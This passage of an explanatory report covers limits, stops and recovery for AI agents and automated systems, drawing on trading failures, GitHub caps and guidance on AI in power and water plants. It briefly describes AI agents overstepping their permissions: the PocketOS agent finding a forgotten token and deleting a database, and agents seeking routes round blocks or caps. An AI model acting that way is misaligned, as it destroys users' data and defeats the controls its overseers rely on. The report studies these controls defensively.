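- L3: someone has measured how well it works.
- L4: an identifiable user reports relying on it in real work.

L4, the highest grade, means only that someone used the method, whether or not it worked. A separate scale from E0 to E5 grades the evidence that anyone uses the system in production. Eleven of the 12 research systems reached only E1, which covers benchmarks and demonstrations.

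| Recovery method | Research systems that measured it (of 12) | Practical systems that at least document it (of 38) | Practical systems with a report of real use (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved point | 1 | 37 | 27 |
| Retrying | 2 | 38 | 20 |
| Rollback of the agent's own changes | 6 | 34 | 15 |
| Compensation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Validation | 6 | 38 | 7 |
| Human approval | 2 | 37 | 22 |
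| Sandbox | 0 | 37 | 12 |
| Logs | 2 | 38 | 25 |

Researchers mostly measure rollback, validation and compensation, while users mostly report resuming, reading logs and approving actions. The two practical systems that document compensation, Langflow and Letta, use it only to clean up their own records when a later step fails, so neither would refund a payment an agent made by mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback, and few of those could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

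Of 128 reports of real use, only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear. Resuming from a saved point led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because users could use them to find out what had happened and repair it themselves.

These figures aren't success rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is complaints on GitHub, and people rarely post there when undo works. A product with many users will also collect more reported failures than an unused research prototype. Comparing the methods is more informative because the same bias affects all of them, though perhaps not equally.

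Language models did the initial grading, and two of them agreed on 298 of 400 grades. Hapuarachchi then checked the final labels himself. He also co-wrote the paper on log-based compensation, which gives him a reason to stress that products lack it. But a single counterexample would disprove the finding that nobody reports using compensation, and he published his data.

Products may lack compensation for good reasons. Coding agents mostly change files, which Git can restore, and their developers don't know which outside services users will connect. The lack of compensation matters more for agents that handle orders, bookings and payments.

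### Can anything after the fact reduce irreversible harm?

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, prove mathematically that review and rollback cannot reduce the harm from irreversible actions below a certain floor. Only prevention, which makes the action impossible for the agent, can lower that floor.

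The theorem concerns a company that limits its average loss in the worst sessions, such as the worst 1%. With no prevention, that average is at least:

floor = θ × min(1, p ÷ s)

Here θ is the minimum loss from an irreversible event, p is the share of sessions that contain one, and s is the share of sessions counted as the worst. In the paper's invented example, an agent makes an irrevocable transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.594% of sessions. Even if review and rollback removed every other loss, 59.4% of the worst 1% of sessions would contain such a transfer. The average loss in that worst 1% would be at least $29,700, above the company's limit of $2,500.

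The proof assumes that losses add up in a simple way, that enough review or rollback can shrink recoverable losses towards zero, and that the company considers a finite list of threats. But the conclusion comes almost entirely from one further assumption, that neither review nor rollback affects irreversible events.

This is true by definition for rollback, and it is also true of review after the action, such as reading the logs the next morning. It isn't true of an approval gate, which can stop an irreversible transfer before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks a share q of such actions, the floor falls to (1 − q) times its earlier value. They call their result a claim about how a particular system is built, "not a universal law", and in one of their simulations, review blocks irreversible actions.

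How much a reviewer helps depends on the share of dangerous actions it blocks. If it blocked the same share as Anthropic's testers did, the floor in the example would fall from $29,700 to about $25,700. If it blocked 89%, as the action classifier did, the floor would fall to about $3,300, which is still over the limit. So the practical advice often still holds even where the assumption fails, because a gate that misses one dangerous action in ten may not be good enough for a $50,000 transfer.

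A later chapter extends the argument to monitoring while the agent works. If irreversible events occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), however many monitors the company adds. At one event every ten years, the chance in any one year is 9.5%. This result assumes that the event is instantaneous and its rate depends only on what the agent can do.

The second assumption often fails in real incidents. The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could delete anything, so a monitor that halted it when it opened the token file would have prevented the deletion. Monitoring can therefore lower the rate. The assumption fits better when the first visible sign of trouble is the harmful action itself, such as an email to the wrong customer.

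Whether an event is instantaneous is often a design choice. Railway, for example, delayed deletions by 48 hours. Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory delay or confirmation step as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. That is reasonable, but it makes the theorem partly a matter of definition. A person's approval counts as prevention if the system always requires it, but as runtime control if a monitor triggers the request, even if the same person answers the same question.

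More outside services could offer such a delay. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should let agents make tentative changes, which take effect only after confirmation. A hotel, for example, could hold a room while the agent looks for a flight, and release it without charge if the agent doesn't find one. The shop with the lamp could have avoided its refund the same way, by placing a hold on the customer's card and collecting the money only after booking a courier.

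## Automated trading: order limits and automatic stops

A trading firm usually can't take back a completed trade, so firms and exchanges try to stop bad orders before they reach the market, or to halt trading soon after something goes wrong. Trading probably provides the longest record of fast automated systems connected to live infrastructure. The programs in that record followed fixed rules and, unlike today's AI agents, couldn't look for another method when blocked. But their failures show how well a limit works when software repeats a mistake faster than people can react.

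### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made it send millions of unwanted orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

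The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The gradual rollout didn't reveal the mistake, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

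At 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems began sending emails to staff that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. SMARS made about four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which then started running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

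Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. On average the position grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about one second. If the firm had lost the same share of this smaller position as it did of the full one, the loss would have been about $140,000. The loss would have been higher than this estimate because orders already at the exchanges could still have gone through.

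### What the market access rule requires

Knight's failures broke an existing rule. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop two kinds of order before they leave the firm:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
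- orders that look like errors, because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate other orders

Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $50 million and has used $45 million of it. The broker's software should refuse a new order for $10 million. It should also refuse an order for 100,000 shares if the broker has capped this customer's orders at 10,000. The size check has to cover the total ordered over a short period as well as each single order, since a program can split a huge order into small pieces.

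The position of these checks matters as much as their content. Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but they came before SMARS, the program that multiplied the orders. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Similarly, if an AI agent writes a script that sends 10,000 deletions, a check on the agent's request covers only the one command that runs the script.

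The rule also requires a review at least once a year and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but in the first review it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data on a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case over SMARS, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

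### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's loss, a trader at Citigroup's London business made a typing error that tested both hard limits and soft warnings. The account below comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

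The trader checked the size, but only in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Market data was also missing from a soft warning for baskets over $100 million, so the warning appeared without the basket's value. Missing data therefore weakened both checks, a common-cause failure like the one in *Challenger*'s O-rings.

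A pop-up window then listed 711 messages, some for hard limits and most for soft warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, and the software cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard limit. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Value | Reason |
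|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked 58 orders | $248 billion | Each was over $2 billion or 200 million shares |
| Soft warnings blocked none | $0 | The trader dismissed them |
| The trading system rejected seven orders | $7 billion | Missing data and markets closed for the holiday |
| Automatic controls suspended 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | Orders came too fast, prices moved too far, or another control applied |
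| The trader cancelled the rest | $24.6 billion | The trader noticed the error |
| Sold before the cancellation | $1.4 billion | – |

The hard limits stopped 56% of the basket even though the trader hadn't understood the mistake, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. This one event can't show how often soft warnings work, because a trader who heeds one doesn't end up in a regulator's notice. But it shows that 711 warnings in one window can be as easy to dismiss as one.

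Hard limits also have to apply to the right quantity. Citigroup's $2 billion limit applied to each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup had imposed a hard limit on whole baskets at its New York desk since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion, but it had not been extended to London. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled every order. But a $4 billion limit would still have allowed a mistake of $3.9 billion, 67 times the sale the trader intended.

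Slow execution probably prevented a much larger loss. The trader had chosen an algorithm that would spread the sales over the rest of the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold only $1.4 billion. The algorithm was meant to get a good average price, but it also acted as a rate limit, which gave the trader time to see an unexpected position in a risk system at 9:07 and cancel the orders at 9:10.

The staff responsible for oversight didn't intervene in time. The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of these alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket and followed up four hours later.

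Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The bank soon introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

Citigroup had also loosened an automatic control that suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it for more than two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

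### Halting the whole market

US exchanges introduced their own automatic stops, market-wide trading halts often called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

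A halt doesn't require anyone to know whether there was a mistake or who made it. It gives traders time to find buyers, check their own systems and raise cash. However, it doesn't address the cause of the price fall, and people who urgently need to sell have to wait.

The 7% halt was triggered on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as markets reacted to the pandemic. A working group set up by the exchanges and the industry concluded a year later that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The index didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. But it closed 12% down on 16 March, so the pause didn't stop that day's fall, and there is no way to know what would have happened without it.

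Critics argue that the prospect of a halt can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. If traders expect trading to stop when the index has fallen 7%, they have a reason to sell when it has fallen 6%, and their sales push it towards the threshold. March 2020 is a poor test of this effect, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening and left little time for a rush to sell. The fourth, on 18 March, came after several hours of trading.

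China's experience in January 2016 supports the critics. Its new rules paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits were reached on the first trading day and again three days later. The second time, the day's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of the market reopening. Regulators then suspended the system. Chinese share prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rush to sell may explain only part of the decline. But the thresholds were two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so traders who hadn't sold before the pause had good reason to hurry before the market closed for the day.

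### Limits on AI agents in 2026

Cloud and code-hosting companies now face a similar problem, because agents can act much more often than people. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. The total is around six million deployments a day, according to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about software releases. Paddo warns that this total includes previews, which agents create in large numbers. The agents' share of deployments therefore doesn't measure how many of their changes reach the live version of an app.

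Vercel announced short-lived credentials, approval features and a read-only default for its own agent at the same time. It didn't mention a cap on how often agents may deploy.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, has introduced several caps, some of which protect the people who review code. Since June 2026, the owners of a repository (a project's store of code) have been able to limit how many pull requests each user without write access can have open there (GitHub, 2026). In August, GitHub also let organisations manage this limit centrally (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

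GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit. The limit helps reviewers keep up, which should raise g, the share of harmful changes they stop. But drafts don't count, owners can exempt trusted contributors, and a per-repository limit doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories. GitHub is exploring controls for this last problem.

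GitHub also limits the agents in its agentic workflows, which do jobs such as sorting bug reports. These agents have read-only access. To change something, an agent submits a request, and a separate program with write permission carries it out within set limits, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

| Limit on an agentic workflow | Setting |
|---|---|
| Pull requests opened per run | 1 by default |
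| Pull requests closed per run | 10 |
| Files changed per pull request | 100 by default |
| AI spending per run | $10 by default (1,000 credits) |
| Runs started per user | Optional, from 1 to 10 in a chosen period of up to three hours |

Suppose an owner allows each user five runs an hour. If a faulty workflow closes the wrong pull requests on every run, one user's runs can close at most 50 in an hour and cost about $50. However, the limits on actions don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

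A spending cap is also a weak safeguard for live systems, because a destructive command can cost almost nothing to produce. GitHub limits how much text the models in its coding assistant, Copilot, can process for each user per session and per week. It tightened these limits in spring 2026 because long-running agents, often several at once, were using far more computing power than it had planned for. The limits protect GitHub's servers and budget, but the one-line request that deleted PocketOS's database would have fitted easily within them.

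### What a cap can and can't prevent

In the earlier formula, a rate limit lowers k, the number of repetitions, but not c, the damage from each one. Suppose an agent misreads a rule about inactive customers and starts deleting the wrong records from a database of 200,000. It deletes 200 a minute, and someone notices after half an hour. The table compares this with the same agent making the same mistake in one command.

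| Mistake | No cap | At most 50 delete commands an hour | At most 50 deleted records an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command per record, for half an hour | 6,000 records lost | 50 lost | 50 lost |
| One command for the whole table | 200,000 lost | 200,000 lost | None lost |
| One request to delete the disk | 200,000 lost | 200,000 lost | 200,000 lost |

If each lost record costs $5, the cap on commands reduces the cost of the first mistake from $30,000 to $250. It doesn't reduce the $1 million cost of the second mistake, because that mistake takes only one command and the cap allows 50.

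The cap on records works better because it measures the command's effect. The database can run the deletion provisionally, count the affected records and cancel the command if the number is too high. Trading limits do something similar when they measure the value of orders as well as their number. But a request to delete the disk goes to the hosting provider rather than the database, so the provider has to refuse or delay it, as Railway now does.

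A single deletion can disrupt a large service. Paddo describes an AWS outage in October 2025 in which two copies of a program that managed internet addresses got out of sync, and one deleted a record that had just gone live. The database service DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and the effects on other services lasted about fourteen. Even a very low cap on deletions would not have prevented this.

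Caps work much better against a fault that multiplies. GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026, after traffic grew faster than one of its components could handle. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that errors in some Copilot services set off a retry loop, in which users' software kept repeating failed requests. The newsletter Main Branch attributes the loop to a bug in the code editor VS Code and reports that traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. AI agents didn't cause the bug, but GitHub's traffic had been growing quickly, and monthly commits (saved changes to code) had doubled since April to 2.9 billion.

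GitHub responded with retry limits and retry budgets for the connections between its own services. A retry limit caps the attempts for each failed request, and a retry budget caps retries as a share of all traffic. If 8,000 requests a second are failing and programs try each one ten times, the servers receive 80,000 requests a second. A limit of two retries reduces that to 24,000, and a budget that allows one retry for every ten original requests reduces it to 8,800.

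An AI agent may also change its behaviour because of a cap, much as traders may sell before a halt. An agent that has used 49 of its 50 delete commands could combine the remaining deletions into one command. This seems plausible because Amazon's Eric Brandwine found that agents look for another route when a permission blocks them. Capping the number of records deleted, rather than the number of commands, would prevent this.

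### Automatic stops for agents

An automatic stop, unlike a cap, ends the activity until someone restarts it. Claude Code uses a mild version when it returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. Companies that release software often use a stronger version, in which a program monitors each new release and withdraws it if errors rise. According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases for failing checks.

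Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. A false alarm only delays a company that can try again, but it does more harm when an agent is repairing an outage, because stopping the agent leaves the service broken.

An automatic stop works best when a change also spreads slowly. Vercel lets customers release a new version to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. If an agent breaks the checkout page and a monitor detects the fault after two hours, 95% of users never see it. A database change doesn't get the same protection if all users share one database.

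The stop also has to leave the system in a safe state. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one table to another and deletes each original after copying it. If an automatic stop interrupts it halfway, each table holds half the records, and the app may not work with either. The developers could avoid this by having the agent copy all the records first and delete the originals only after a check has passed.

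Even if each agent has a safe limit, a company's agents can do too much damage together. If 300 agents can each delete 50 records an hour, together they can delete 15,000. Few agents would go wrong in the same hour if their mistakes were independent, but agents that run on the same model may all misread the same instruction. Nagaraj and Lee argue that because of this shared weakness, the worst losses can't be reduced below a certain level by adding more agents. The market access rule addresses a similar problem by requiring an overall threshold for the firm, and a company could set one for all its agents at the database.

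### How limits loosen

A tight limit slows legitimate work. An agent that can delete only 50 records an hour would need 100 hours to delete 5,000 outdated ones. Someone will probably raise the limit for that job and may then forget to lower it.

Software can make a limit easier to raise. When an agent's pull request exceeds GitHub's limit of 100 files, the error message gives the exact number of files and the name of the setting to change, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. This helps with a workflow that regularly updates 250 generated files, but it also helps someone in a hurry raise the limit without asking why the agent is changing so many files.

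Limits that exist to control costs may loosen for commercial reasons. GitHub (2026) promised to relax Copilot's usage limits once it started charging customers by usage. Customers' budgets would then control the spending. But a company that wants more work from its agents can raise its budget without considering what else those agents might do.

Companies could make exceptions expire. Citigroup had a good reason to raise its price threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, since the old threshold would have suspended many normal orders. If the software had returned to 5% after 30 days unless someone renewed the change, the bank would have had to justify the higher threshold about 25 times before the trader's error.

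## Official guidance on AI in power, water and industrial control

US law requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, but companies that use AI to run power grids, waterworks and factories have so far mostly received advice. A leading example is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and the NSA. The NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December 2025.

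### Why physical errors are different

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a pump adds more or less chlorine.

Suppose an AI program adjusts the dosing target, and a dirty sensor reads too low, so the program raises the dose. An engineer who notices an hour later can restore the old target in seconds, but that won't fix the overdosed water already in the mains.

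Stopping can also be dangerous. Switching off the waterworks would end the overdose but also cut off the town's water. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can halt with one button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence.

Leveson and colleagues' distinction between a natural process and the system around it matters here because a physical process, such as the one in a boiler, can't be made to wait. CISA and its partners list "tighter coupling of actions" among the risks of AI in power, water and industrial control systems because it makes cascading failures more likely.

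### What the guidance asks for

The guidance sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Sensors and motors are at level 0, controllers and control rooms are at levels 1 to 3, and office networks are at levels 4 and 5. Companies typically use small predictive models at the lower levels, for example to detect a failing pump. They usually use language models on office networks, with data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

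The guidance recommends keeping the two areas apart by sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. Suppose the waterworks wants an AI agent to predict pump failures. A program inside the control network sends readings every minute to a holding server, which logs everything that passes through. The agent reads the copies and sends its prediction to an engineer. The strictest version uses a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back through it.

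This protects the plant better than a narrow credential. The PocketOS agent found a forgotten key and used it at once, but a key to the waterworks' pumps would be useless to an agent with no connection to them. The agent can still give bad advice, and an engineer may act on it at the plant, just as an Amazon engineer acted on an AI tool's mistake in March. The exported data also needs protection, since attackers could use it to plan a more precise attack.

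The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. If the AI only recommends changes, engineers can put its recommendations through their normal approval process. The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They suggest setting thresholds at which a person steps in. For example, the waterworks could let its program vary the chlorine dose by up to 10%, but make it wait for an operator before a larger change or when two sensors give conflicting readings.

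With such thresholds, staff get fewer requests than if they had to approve every action, which should reduce approval fatigue, but false alarms can bring it back. The guidance advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a program checks 200 machines a day, and 20 real faults occur in a year. If it detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the other checks, staff get 18 real alarms and about 730 false ones that year, so about one alarm in 42 is real.

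Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, starting with simple simulations that engineers can repeat quickly. More realistic tests follow, some with "hardware in the loop", which connects real controllers to a simulated plant. Only then should the AI move to the live plant for further testing. A simulated plant is a less faithful copy than a duplicated database because it contains only the behaviour its designers knew about, whereas Neon can duplicate every customer record. According to the guidance, data on rare safety events is also hard to capture.

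Finally, the agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the change when the AI performs badly. A waterworks that can't disable the AI in a new controller can't revert, even if its emergency plan calls for it. The agencies also advise buyers to negotiate for the right to switch AI features off, and to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection.

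The guidance also calls for logs that identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Many companies seem far from having such logs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

### What the law requires

All of this is voluntary, and the guidance says that it doesn't override existing law. According to Perez, Congress hasn't created a federal system for stopping AI, and state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosure instead. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven.

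The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

| Subject | The joint guidance advises | The AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person in the loop for critical actions | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
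| Failure | Reverting to conventional automation or manual control | Resilience to errors and faults, for which a backup plan is one option |
| Testing | Test equipment first, then the live plant | Testing before the system goes on sale or into service |
| Network | Data goes out, with no lasting access back in | Protection against attacks, with no particular network design |
| Staff | Keeping the skills to run the plant by hand | Competent, trained people to oversee the AI |

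None of the duties in the right-hand column applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, as National Law Review confirms. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by that date.

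The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's introduction says that a system meant only for optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't have a safety purpose, and that the supplier determines the purpose. A supplier could therefore avoid the first test by describing a program that balances a power grid as a way to cut costs. The program may still meet the second test if its failure could black out a hospital, but this is open to dispute.

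A supplier also gets a grace period if it has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties start. It can then keep selling the same design without meeting them. Industrial equipment often stays in use for decades, so this exemption could last a long time, but it ends if the supplier changes the design significantly. This gives suppliers that want to keep the exemption a reason to avoid large updates, although the joint guidance recommends updating AI models regularly.

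### Four harms in five, with no stop

Perez also examined how often anyone or anything stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents, using a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the system was not stopped.

That figure is weak evidence about power stations, because it covers AI harm of every kind, including false information, and because successful stops are rarely reported. Perez's breakdown of cases where a stop would have been possible but didn't happen is more useful. In cases of informational, economic and societal harm, mostly no one had the legal or institutional authority to order a stop. In cases of physical harm and harm from agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing. For a waterworks, then, equipment that can stop the AI safely would probably help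 more than a law specifying who may stop it.

Installing a stop button isn't enough either, because people may not press it. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez objects that this doesn't settle who should press it, on what evidence, and who is accountable if nobody does.

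His proposed reform has two layers. The first would require companies to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at each point where someone could halt it, and would give authorities emergency powers to order a stop. The second covers cases in which the stop fails, and includes fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For essential services, this would amount to a duty to keep supplying people when the AI is switched off. Such a duty would also make the first layer more credible, because an operator who suspects a fault will hesitate to stop the AI if doing so cuts off a town's water.

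### The case for letting AI act directly

Grid operators have good reasons to want closer integration. Electricity generation has to match consumption at every moment to keep the grid's frequency steady, at 50 hertz in Europe. When a weather forecast is wrong or a power station changes its output, the operator pays other producers or consumers to make up the difference. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, says its staff had the data to choose the best offers but often lacked time to analyse it.

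Swissgrid first built a tool that only gave advice. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, so the company brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025 it turned the tool into an "autopilot" that predicts how much balancing energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without approval. Operators regularly check the results. The earlier approval step had failed in an unusual way, because operators mostly ignored the recommendations instead of approving nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did. Swissgrid gives no figures for savings or mistakes.

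The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) makes a broader argument for AI based on speed. It says that people work in minutes while AI systems can detect a fault and redirect power in milliseconds, and that a grid with more solar and wind power needs faster reactions. It relies on quotations from companies that sell energy equipment, and one of its two authors works for the consultancy Accenture. Speed alone is also a weak argument for AI, since conventional protective relays have long disconnected faulty lines in a fraction of a second. AI's advantage is greater when the system has to choose among many possible responses.

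China's State Grid has tried both AI advice and direct AI control in Zhejiang province. China Daily (2025) reports that an AI adviser helped a dispatcher in Jiaxing handle a fault in July 2025, hours after a typhoon. In Xinchang County on 12 June 2026, an AI system issued the commands itself. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that solar output had surged and power was flowing backwards through the local grid. The system ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to halt and changing how five power lines operated. The area's use of local renewable energy rose by about 32% in a year, though new solar panels could account for some of the increase.

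At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI controls the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, trained the AI on a simulator of the plant, tested it, and introduced it in three phases. Yokogawa also connected the AI through the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. The companies were still evaluating the system, but their own early figures show 10–15% less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5% less use of electricity, and far less manual intervention by operators.

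Xinhua calls the Xinchang program an agent, and Yokogawa uses the same word for the one at Fadhili, but neither appears to be a language model that chooses among tools. The Xinchang program learned by trial and reward. Both are therefore narrower than the coding agents that deleted databases, and probably easier to test. All three deployments are outside the EU, so they provide no evidence of how the AI Act will work.

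Direct control reduces the separation between a program and the equipment it controls. A program that halts a hydropower unit needs a path into the control network, so the company cannot use a strict one-way link. It has to rely instead on limits, conventional safety systems and fallback to manual control.

### Whether people can still take over

CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine, and note that involving people in decisions keeps them in practice. They don't estimate how quickly skills fade, and no such measurement has been published for any of the three deployments. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a New York audit of utilities' use of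 AI found a risk in "growing dependency".

A reliable AI gives operators little practice in handling its failures. Suppose a plant has five crews and its AI fails once every two years. Each crew then faces a failure about once in ten years, and many operators will have changed jobs by then. Those who remain may face their first failure during a storm or an equipment fault, because unusual conditions are the most likely to make the AI fail.

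Regular drills would help, and they needn't cost much. If each of the five crews ran the plant by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, manual control would cover five of about 91 shifts. A plant with savings like Fadhili's would lose about 5.5% of those savings. But managers can see the lost savings every month, while the loss of skill stays hidden until the AI fails, so drills are easy to cut. The AI Act's training duties don't clearly prevent this. Companies already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and high-risk systems will need competent overseers, but neither duty explicitly requires anyone to practise running the plant without AI.

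Swissgrid's operators could probably still activate balancing energy by hand, at a higher price, because they did it for decades. People hired since 2025 have had less chance to learn. The task may also become too complex to do by hand. Swissgrid says its real-time complexity already exceeds what people can analyse, although it was explaining why operators couldn't always find the cheapest option. If a grid comes to depend on decisions that people can't make in time, practice won't preserve manual fallback.

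The fallback would then have to be conventional automation, which doesn't lose skills from lack of practice but can stop working if nobody maintains it. An old control program behind a new AI could fail as Knight Capital's disused Power Peg function did, for example if someone replaces a pump or sensor without retesting the program. The best check is to switch the AI off on a planned day, when staff are ready, and see whether the plant keeps running.
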